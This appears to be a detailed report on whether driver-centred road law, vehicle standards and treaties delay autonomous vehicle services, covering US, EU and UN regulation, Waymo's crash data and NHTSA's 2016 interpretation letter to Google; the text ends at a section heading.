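# Do Road Laws and Infrastructure Built for Human Drivers Hold Back Autonomous Driving?

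## What does it mean for road law to assume a human driver?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus that a computer can drive, at least some of the time, without a person watching the road. Several American cities already have automated taxis. Legislators and engineers wrote most road law when every vehicle had a human driver, and it often refers to the driver's eyes, hands, feet, seat or licence. A vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat can break such a rule even when it drives well. Regulators, companies and safety advocates disagree about how much this matters. Some think old rules keep useful vehicles off the road, while others think deployment would have to wait anyway for better software, lower costs or a more willing public.

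A human-driver assumption is a requirement in a rule, or a feature of the road, that makes sense or that a vehicle can meet only if a person is driving. In a report to Congress, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which sets and enforces vehicle standards, found this assumption in three places in its standard on vehicle lighting. The standard assumes a driver and manual controls, it refers to the driver's location, and its compliance tests have someone operate the controls. A driverless shuttle with excellent headlamps could still be unable to pass, because the test procedure involves using a switch that the shuttle lacks.

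Many rules that mention a driver cause no trouble for autonomous vehicles. Software can obey a speed limit as well as a person can. A driverless taxi with a steering wheel and pedals can also meet existing vehicle standards, and most driverless taxis so far have kept these controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

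### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a person watching the road. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, of which only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. Level 1 adds help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, but the person must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system doesn't need a person to take over, within stated conditions. Level 5 would have no such conditions, and nobody sells it.

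SAE levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a city street and Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level depends on the system's design, regardless of what the people in the car do. Under SAE's definitions, someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

Most of the legal trouble starts at Level 4, where the car no longer needs a human driver. Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in the fallback, which is what happens when something breaks or conditions change. A Level 3 system that cannot continue warns the driver and then hands back control, whereas a Level 4 system must always deal with the problem itself, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains. An earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), already required a Level 4 system to be able to reach a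 "minimal risk condition", which in practice usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. If a stone cracks a sensor on a Level 4 taxi on a fast road, for example, the taxi slows, pulls on to the shoulder and stops without needing the passenger to do anything.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE terms, distinguishes two forms of Level 4: cars that a person can also drive, whose owners may have to take the wheel to reach some destinations, and vehicles that no person can drive, which will not go everywhere. The Congressional Research Service lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the cities with Level 4 taxi or ride-hailing services.

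The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the developer designed the system. A feature's domain might be traffic jams on freeways, or a single neighbourhood in good weather. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. Whether a system is ready therefore depends on the domain, and an automated taxi may be ready for a dry city with wide streets but years away from being ready for a snowy one.

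People can still help from a distance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) announced new terms for this support, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that they describe two distinct functions. In remote assistance, a person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. For example, when a taxi stops behind a badly parked van, a person in an office confirms that it may go round, and the taxi plans and steers its own path. In remote driving, the person in the office steers and brakes. Only remote driving therefore involves a human driver who could hold a licence or answer for a mistake.

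### The layers of rules

A vehicle must satisfy five kinds of rules before it can serve the public, and each kind assumes a human driver in some way. Construction rules assume a foot-operated brake, and licensing rules allow only a person to hold a licence. Traffic rules expect the driver to understand a police officer's wave. Under liability rules, a claim for harm can depend on whether the driver was careless. Finally, road users must follow signs, markings and signals designed for human eyes.

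In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and manufacturers certify their own vehicles to them. The agency has proposed amending six of these standards for vehicles without manual controls, but the existing text still applied in early December 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

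NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* lists the states' responsibilities as licensing drivers, registering vehicles, making and enforcing traffic law, and regulating insurance and liability. Trucks are a partial exception because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has its own rules on matters such as driver qualifications and working hours. Lockridge (2026) notes in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that those rules were also written on the assumption that a human would be driving.

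The Federal Highway Administration sets national standards for signs, markings and signals, while the states design and maintain highways, a role that NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Highway Officials* describes. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation, in its national strategy of September 2026, expects automated vehicles to cope with existing roads and does not expect road owners to invest specially for them in the foreseeable future.

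The division between federal and state power is less clear than this suggests. If a federal vehicle standard exists, any state standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it. But no federal standard yet prescribes how an ADS must drive, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, so states can pass their own laws on this. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026) promises the first federal standards for automated driving competency, and Smith thinks such a standard could arguably displace some state rules.

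Congress could also change how authority is divided between federal and state governments. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would override state and local bans on driverless passenger vehicles, though in August 2026 the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* called such a law unlikely in the current session. State highway officials would resist losing control of traffic rules. The AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* gives their position that vehicle safety is a federal duty and traffic rules should stay with states and localities.

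Smith notes that a jury applying state liability law can find a vehicle defective even if it met every federal standard. Traffic violations can also matter under vehicle law. If an ADS runs a red light, it violates state traffic law, and the violation may also be evidence of a safety defect for NHTSA. Fischer finds this connection in the new strategy.

Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. The European Union has had a procedure for driverless systems since 2022. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, mostly covers the vehicle itself and leaves member states the right to regulate how such vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report on putting the regulation into practice, explains to national regulators that national law therefore has to change as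 well. The EU scheme also caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian monitor of EU law.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that more countries can share for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must make a documented case that the system is safe and run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

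American self-certification and type approval handle gaps in the rules differently. An American manufacturer facing an unclear standard can certify its vehicle, sell it and risk a dispute with NHTSA afterwards. Under type approval, a manufacturer needs a certificate before selling the vehicle, and an authority with no procedure for driverless vehicles cannot issue one.

### Four ways the assumption can delay a service

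Road law assumes a human driver most bluntly when it bans vehicles without one. A state's code might say, for example, that "no vehicle shall move on a public road unless a licensed person occupies the driver's seat." A robotaxi company could not start there, however good its software. New York has a ban of this kind, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The governor's office proposed a bill in 2026 to allow driverless testing and quickly shelved it. The ban therefore also reflects a recent political choice, even if its wording dates from when all drivers were human.

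A law can also permit driverless vehicles in general and still impose a duty they cannot perform. Suppose a traffic code requires any driver who scrapes a parked car to leave a written note with a name and address under its wiper. A driverless taxi can stop, film the damage and telephone the owner, but it cannot write the note. The legislature then has to change the duty, or an official has to grant an exemption (formal permission not to follow a specific rule).

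Uncertainty about whether a rule applies is a less visible obstacle. If a city forbids leaving a vehicle "unattended" with the motor running, lawyers might disagree about whether that covers a driverless taxi waiting for its next passenger, and the company's insurer might want an answer before the launch. How much the uncertainty hinders a company depends heavily on how much legal risk it will accept. Smith recounts that when federal law left it unclear whether driverless vehicles needed mirrors, Zoox certified a vehicle of its own design as fully compliant, while Waymo seemed likely to add the mirrors. An agency can sometimes resolve this kind of uncertainty simply by issuing a letter of interpretation.

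Finally, there may be no procedure for granting permission. For example, a country might allow driverless buses "with the approval of the minister" when the ministry has no application form, criteria or staff for the job. The law doesn't forbid the bus, but nobody processes the operator's request. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, once had a milder version of this problem. It couldn't issue EU small-series approvals for Level 4 vehicles until the 2022 regulation came into force, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

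### The three-date test

A service starts at the latest of three dates: when the technology is ready (*T*), when the law permits it (*L*), and when the business is viable (*B*). A legal obstacle therefore delays the service only if *L* is the last of these dates. Removing the obstacle would then bring the start forward only to the later of *T* and *B*.

A hypothetical company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its system can handle the city safely from 2027, and its costs fall far enough for fares to cover them in 2029. The state requires a licensed person in the driver's seat until 2031, when it repeals the rule and the service starts. The law delayed the service by two years, because the company had no viable business before 2029. The company might claim a four-year delay, counting from when its technology was ready, but repeal in either 2026 or 2028 would still have led to a 2029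 start. If costs had fallen more slowly, so that fares covered them only in 2033, the same ban would have caused no delay.

The law's date is when the last layer of law permits the service, because every layer must permit it. A new federal vehicle standard is not enough for a driverless robotaxi to operate in New York while the state still requires a person behind the wheel. Public opposition has no separate date in the test because it acts through the law when voters want a ban, and through the business when too few people will ride.

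The date when the technology is ready is the hardest to determine, because "ready" means safe enough, and the Congressional Research Service reports no consensus on how to measure that. Technical limits are still real. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, a research survey by Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), lists scarce data, safety requirements and the difficulty of coping with varied environments as constraints on deployment. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that predictions of widespread automated driving had already failed a decade before the UN rules arrived. A service can therefore be late in a place with unfriendly laws without those laws having caused the delay.

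The dates also affect each other, so subtracting one from another can mislead. If a state forbids trials, engineers learn its roads later, and the law causes part of what looks like slow technology. A standard that requires a steering wheel nobody will use may leave the legal date unchanged but delay the business date by raising costs. A cap such as the EU's 1,500 vehicles can let a small service start on time but delay a large one. Subtraction can also overstate the delay caused by law. Where a regulator grants permission only after seeing evidence of safety, the legal date will nearly always fall after the technology's, and some of that gap is the time it takes to find out whether the technology was ready.

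## Can driverless vehicles already drive well enough for the law to be what stops them?

At least one company's vehicles can already drive well enough on some roads. Alphabet's Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and its taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. That record comes almost entirely from city streets in places with little snow. Other American operators publish too little data to calculate their crash rates, so it is mostly unknown when their technology became ready or will become ready.

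### Waymo's crash record

In the best-known study, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark built from police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts that reduction at 96% and lists reductions of 92% in pedestrian crashes, 82% in cyclist and motorcycle crashes, and 85% in suspected serious injuries.

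The 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes is uncertain because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo now puts the human rate at 0.21 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. The true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. The figures include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The improvement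 was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. Only 22% of the 736 incidents across all companies met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those that did, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas.

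The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two qualifying crashes there. Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end collisions by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the 40% difference could be due to chance.

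Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) | Who paid |
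|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police records, adjusted | Serious injury or worse | 85% (about 40–98%) | Waymo |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police records, adjusted | Any injury | 82% (about 79–85%) | Waymo |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police records, adjusted | Serious injury or worse | 95% (about 85–99%) | Waymo |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police records, unadjusted | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% (60–75%) | IIHS |
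| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | Bodily-injury claims | 92% (statistically significant) | Swiss Re and Waymo |

The intervals marked "about" are simple Poisson estimates from the crash counts. They treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they leave out any error in that benchmark, which may well be the larger problem. None of the studies is fully independent, since even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

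Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates, which allows the comparison to cover every operator in the federal data. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Excluding Waymo, the driverless ratio is 0.14, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.45, and most of the remaining crashes involved Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023. A fleet could also have a low ratio and still crash too often.

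### Why a fair benchmark is hard to build

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes. A driverless taxi company must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for the difference. The correction is reasonable, though it relies on a national estimate and reporting habits may differ between cities. Even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about three quarters lower than the human rate.

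The choice of area makes a bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't add unreported crashes. They also count Waymo's own crashes more narrowly. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while theirs gives a more cautious figure of about 76%.

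Differences in the roads driven are harder to correct for. Both groups leave freeways out of the human data because Waymo's taxis drove few or no freeway miles in the periods studied. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from using slower streets, but nobody has the data on mileage by speed limit needed to measure how much.

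Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A taxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the taxi rate with human crashes per mile would make the taxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

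Driverless taxis are also often empty, so a crash is less likely to injure someone. No one was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS examined. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often somebody is injured. But they cannot explain most of the result, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common for Waymo, whose airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

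The benchmark is not very demanding because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not by itself make a system "safe". Beating it does show that replacing an average mile of human driving on those streets with a Waymo mile would probably reduce crashes. A regulator might reasonably want more, such as performance as good as a sober and attentive driver's, but mileage data for such drivers barely exist.

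### Why nobody can yet give a reliable death rate

Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo's 50 million miles to show whether its vehicles are less deadly than human drivers. In the areas that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 involvements over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

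A company with no fatal crashes would need about 136 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was below the human one. A single fatal crash would raise that requirement. If a fleet were half as deadly as human drivers, it would average three fatal crashes over 271 million miles, compared with six for humans. That result would be weak evidence, because drivers at the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by luck. Over a billion miles, the averages would be 11 and 22, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

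These calculations use a single benchmark, from roads that are faster on average than those Waymo drives on, so the real requirement is probably higher. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. The combined figure is encouraging, but a system could in principle be better at preventing serious non-fatal injuries than deaths.

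### How large the services are

Waymo served 15 American cities by late October 2026, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Most of the lower counts are older. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, it counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas the same day. The fifteenth city is probably Las Vegas. In July, Waymo named it as one of its next four cities, along with the three that opened in September, and in October Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its vehicle would carry riders there within weeks.

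FutureSearch takes its fleet figure of 4,488 vehicles from November recall filings. In March 2026, Oh reported Waymo's announcement that it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from 50,000 in May 2024. A spokesperson was still using the 500,000 figure in November, so the true number may well be higher. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000. California accounts for a large share, with about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

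Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the nearest rival in scale, reporting more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car to supervise. Amazon's Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas with a vehicle it designed from scratch. Aurora's trucks began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025.

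Ride counts show that a service works commercially, or at least mechanically, but they are little evidence of its safety. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often other operators' vehicles crash, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Waymo's results can't substitute for the other operators' results because the systems are different, and a heavy truck at 65 mph takes much farther to stop than a taxi on a city street.

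### Where the driving still fails

Crash rates miss some kinds of bad driving, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In January 2026 federal investigators began examining cases in Austin in which Waymo vehicles drove improperly near stopped school buses. Waymo's co-chief executive said a software release had addressed the problem but was not a total fix, because each situation with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

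The same month, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. It had braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo argues that a human driver would have done worse. That may be true, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier near a school.

Unusual conditions cause trouble too. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles after one of them entered floodwater. A person who sees a flooded road may not know how deep the water is, but usually knows that the depth matters. A company that includes rain in its operational design domain also has to deal with the effects of rain on the road. In late November storms led Waymo to pause service in the Bay Area for about two days, FutureSearch reports. A Level 4 operator should pause when conditions go beyond what the system was designed for, but riders then have no service until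 it resumes.

There is also little evidence about freeway driving. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its vehicles entered work zones, and that the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo's good record on city streets could not have settled that concern, because it includes almost no freeway driving.

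In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the driving system of Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, could change lanes competently. An investigation does not establish a defect, but changing lanes is part of ordinary driving, so doubt about a system's ability to do it counts more against its readiness than doubt about how it handles floods.

Permission can also come too early, as it did for Cruise. The company was carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2023 when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In the IIHS data, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage, but these figures don't suggest that the two companies were equally ready.

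Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Nobody runs a public taxi service with results like these, and the test scenarios differ from ordinary traffic. But Waymo's system is also SAE Level 4, so the level alone doesn't show whether a vehicle is ready.

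### How much help the cars get from people

Waymo's taxis use remote assistance in difficult or unusual situations. The company says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme follows industry best practice. If a cyclist swerves in front of the taxi, the software still has to react by itself, because consulting a remote assistant would take too long.

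The services therefore rely on people mainly to keep the vehicles moving, and much less to avoid sudden collisions. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at dark traffic lights as their requests for human confirmation piled up. A stalled taxi may not appear in injury statistics, even if it blocks a junction for half an hour.

Teoh and colleagues found that federal crash reports do not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, which makes it difficult to compare companies' use of remote staff. Cruise listed a remote operator in its driverless crashes, while Waymo listed none, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. The published crash rates are best read as results for a whole service, meaning the vehicle, its maps, its remote staff and the managers who decide when to suspend it. A law that permitted the vehicle but made it impossible to use remote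 staff would permit a service that nobody has tested at scale.

### Where readiness is best shown

The strongest evidence that driverless vehicles can already drive well enough comes from Waymo's service on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo has driven more than 67 million driverless miles in each city, and both Waymo and IIHS find lower crash rates there. Waymo's newer figures for Austin and Atlanta also look good, but they cover fewer miles and have so far had less outside checking. If one of the first three cities named here had kept a rule requiring a person in the driver's seat, that rule could plausibly have been what kept a capable service off the road.

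The case is weaker where conditions differ from those. Analysts caution that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The five cities in the safety figures also get little or no snow. New York's ban, for example, keeps out Waymo, which has an excellent record on dense city streets but no published crash record for a snowy winter. For a new company with no public driving record, outsiders currently can't tell whether the ban is delaying a good service or changing nothing.

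## Who is the driver in law when nobody is at the wheel?

Depending on the country, the driver in law may be the software, the company that owns it, or nobody. Each government has to choose, because traffic law gives most of its duties to "the driver", such as stopping at red lights, staying at the scene of a crash and reporting it to the police. If a country allows driverless taxis without naming a substitute, a cyclist knocked down by one might have nobody to ask for a name and address.

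### Two treaties that require a driver

Many countries base their traffic law on the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic or the 1968 Vienna Convention, which set common rules so that people can drive across borders. Vellinga (2019), a legal scholar at Groningen, points out that both conventions center on the driver. They require every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times.

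Article 8 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) contains the basic rule and also requires the driver to be fit to drive and to know how. Article 13 requires drivers to have enough control to take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands, and to keep to a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see. Software might manage all of this and still not be a "driver", because both the Vienna and Geneva definitions refer to a person. The Geneva Convention, as quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2012), defines a driver as a person who drives or has actual physical control.

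Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* counts 133 countries under the Geneva convention, the Vienna convention or both in 2020. Of these, 52 belonged only to Geneva, 34 only to Vienna and 47 to both. The United States and Japan belong only to Geneva, Germany belongs only to Vienna, and the UK and France belong to both. Mainland China has joined neither.

Governments have read the driver clauses in three ways, according to Smith. On a strict reading, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so a driverless taxi breaks the treaty. On a looser reading, the driver can be anyone with strategic control, such as a person who sets the destination or can order the vehicle to stop. Other governments argue that the clauses don't apply to automated driving at all, because the treaties' drafters never considered it. Smith expected the strict reading to appeal more to civil-law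 countries that had copied the Vienna rules into their own codes, and the other two to common-law countries under the Geneva treaty.

The strict reading fits the treaty's words best, because someone who typed in an address ten minutes ago hardly seems able to control the car "at all times". But a treaty's meaning also depends on how its members apply it, and Smith notes that widespread automated driving could become a strong argument that it is lawful.

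### How Article 34bis got round the problem

In practice, governments could amend only the Vienna Convention. Two-thirds of the Geneva Convention's members must expressly accept any amendment, which in 2020 meant 66 of 99, and no proposal has ever succeeded. Vienna amendments can pass without each member's express acceptance, and several have.

Amending only the Vienna Convention risked implying that the Geneva Convention, whose wording was nearly the same as Vienna's before the amendment, prohibited driverless vehicles. A country that belonged to both treaties might have had to argue that the same taxi had a driver under one treaty but not the other.

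The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), which administers both conventions, had to solve this. It already had a model in the 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention. GlobalAutoRegs lists the 2014 proposal that led to it, in which Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy sought to allow for systems that assist or replace the driver's control. The amendment set conditions under which driver-assistance systems count as compatible with the driver's duty of control, without redefining control.

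Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, uses the same approach. It deems the requirement for a driver satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with the country's technical regulations, any international vehicle rules that apply, and the country's legislation on operating such vehicles. The proposal published by UNECE (2020), the UN commission that hosts WP.1, defines the system as one that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control means steering, managing speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, all in real time.

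Because of the word "deemed", a country can treat the article as a change to the Vienna Convention if it thought driverless cars broke the old text, or as confirmation if it thought they were always lawful. Explaining the amendment to Parliament, the UK government (2021) noted that the UK must comply with the convention as a party to it, and said the amendment was meant to help the responsible use of automated vehicles.

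The article applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless lorry that is lawful in Germany gains no right to enter France. It has no effect in a country that hasn't passed its own legislation. It also deals only with the requirement to have a driver, and leaves open who should perform the driver's duties.

The treaties probably kept few vehicles off the road by themselves. The United States is still bound by Geneva's original driver clause, and Waymo has built its whole service there. Germany passed its driverless law a year before Article 34bis took effect. The treaties may have mattered more in countries that read them strictly, where ministers had a reason to wait. Smith reports that some Vienna members hinted they might leave the convention and rejoin with a reservation if no amendment came in time.

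### What the UN forum has done since

In 2018 WP.1 adopted a non-binding resolution recommending, for example, that automated systems comply with traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger. It adopted another such resolution in 2022, after nine governments drafted a text on what a person in the driver's seat may do while the system drives. In January 2024 Finland, Germany and the UK submitted a paper on the remote management of vehicles that need no human driver inside.

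The forum also set up a group of experts to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) gave May 2023 as the target for an initial set of provisions, with a warning that the dates could slip. The dates did slip, and the timetable in the UN's *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) scheduled another meeting for that December, more than two years after the target.

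The global rules of June 2026 came from a different UN forum, which is responsible for vehicles rather than traffic. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They should help countries that apply them satisfy the technical condition in Article 34bis. Each country will still need its own law on operation that settles who is responsible for the driver's duties.

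### The American case that nobody needed to change the law

American lawyers approached the question differently. In the early 2010s, newspapers and Wikipedia reported that driverless cars were illegal on most American roads. In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2014) began from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, then looked for a prohibition in the Geneva Convention, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of all fifty states. In an earlier post with the same title, Smith (2013) argued more bluntly that an invention is not illegal simply because it is new.

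The treaty could have barred automated driving across the country, since the US Constitution makes treaties binding on the judges of every state, but Smith thought a vehicle would probably comply if a human could intervene. The federal standards contained no general ban. The state codes assumed a licensed human driver using human judgment, which could complicate automated driving, but Smith found almost nothing in them that plainly ruled it out.

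The argument works better for a car with somebody inside than for an empty one. A person in the front seat can intervene, and can hold the licence that the state code assumes. If the car is empty, a lawyer has to stretch words such as "driver" and "operator" to cover a computer or a company, and officials may reject that reading. Smith accepts that much depends on who interprets the law. Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* quotes the view that the issue "comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion", so a state that welcomes automated driving may find that its laws already allow it, while a resistant state will probably find that they don't. A company deciding whether to deploy a thousand taxis might want more legal certainty.

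### NHTSA's letter to Google

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2015, it asked for a firmer answer on how to certify the car to federal standards that refer to a driver. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, which Google's car did not have.

Google suggested several ways for NHTSA to interpret "driver" in its rules. The agency could treat the word as meaningless for this car and ignore the provisions that used it, or take it to mean the self-driving system. For rules about where equipment goes, it could treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whether or not the person sitting there could drive.

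NHTSA (2016) agreed in February to treat the self-driving system as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also confirmed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) reported that federal officials were ready to accept the computer as the driver.

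The rest of the letter was less helpful to Google. The brake standard required a foot control, which the computer could not press even if it counted as the driver. The lighting standard required a turn signal that a person could cancel by hand. In both cases NHTSA thought only a change to the standard could solve the problem, because an interpretation can clarify a rule but can't contradict its plain words. In the meantime Google could apply for an exemption.

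Dashboard controls posed a subtler problem because they have to be within the driver's reach. NHTSA accepted that the controls need only be "operable by" the system. But it had no test for whether a computer could operate them, and it would not conclude that the car complied until it had one. So Google still could not certify the car, even though NHTSA had agreed with its reading of "driver".

The letter also applied only to the facts Google had described and to federal rules on how vehicles are built, so state police could not rely on it to decide whether an empty car had a lawful driver.

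### States that name an operator

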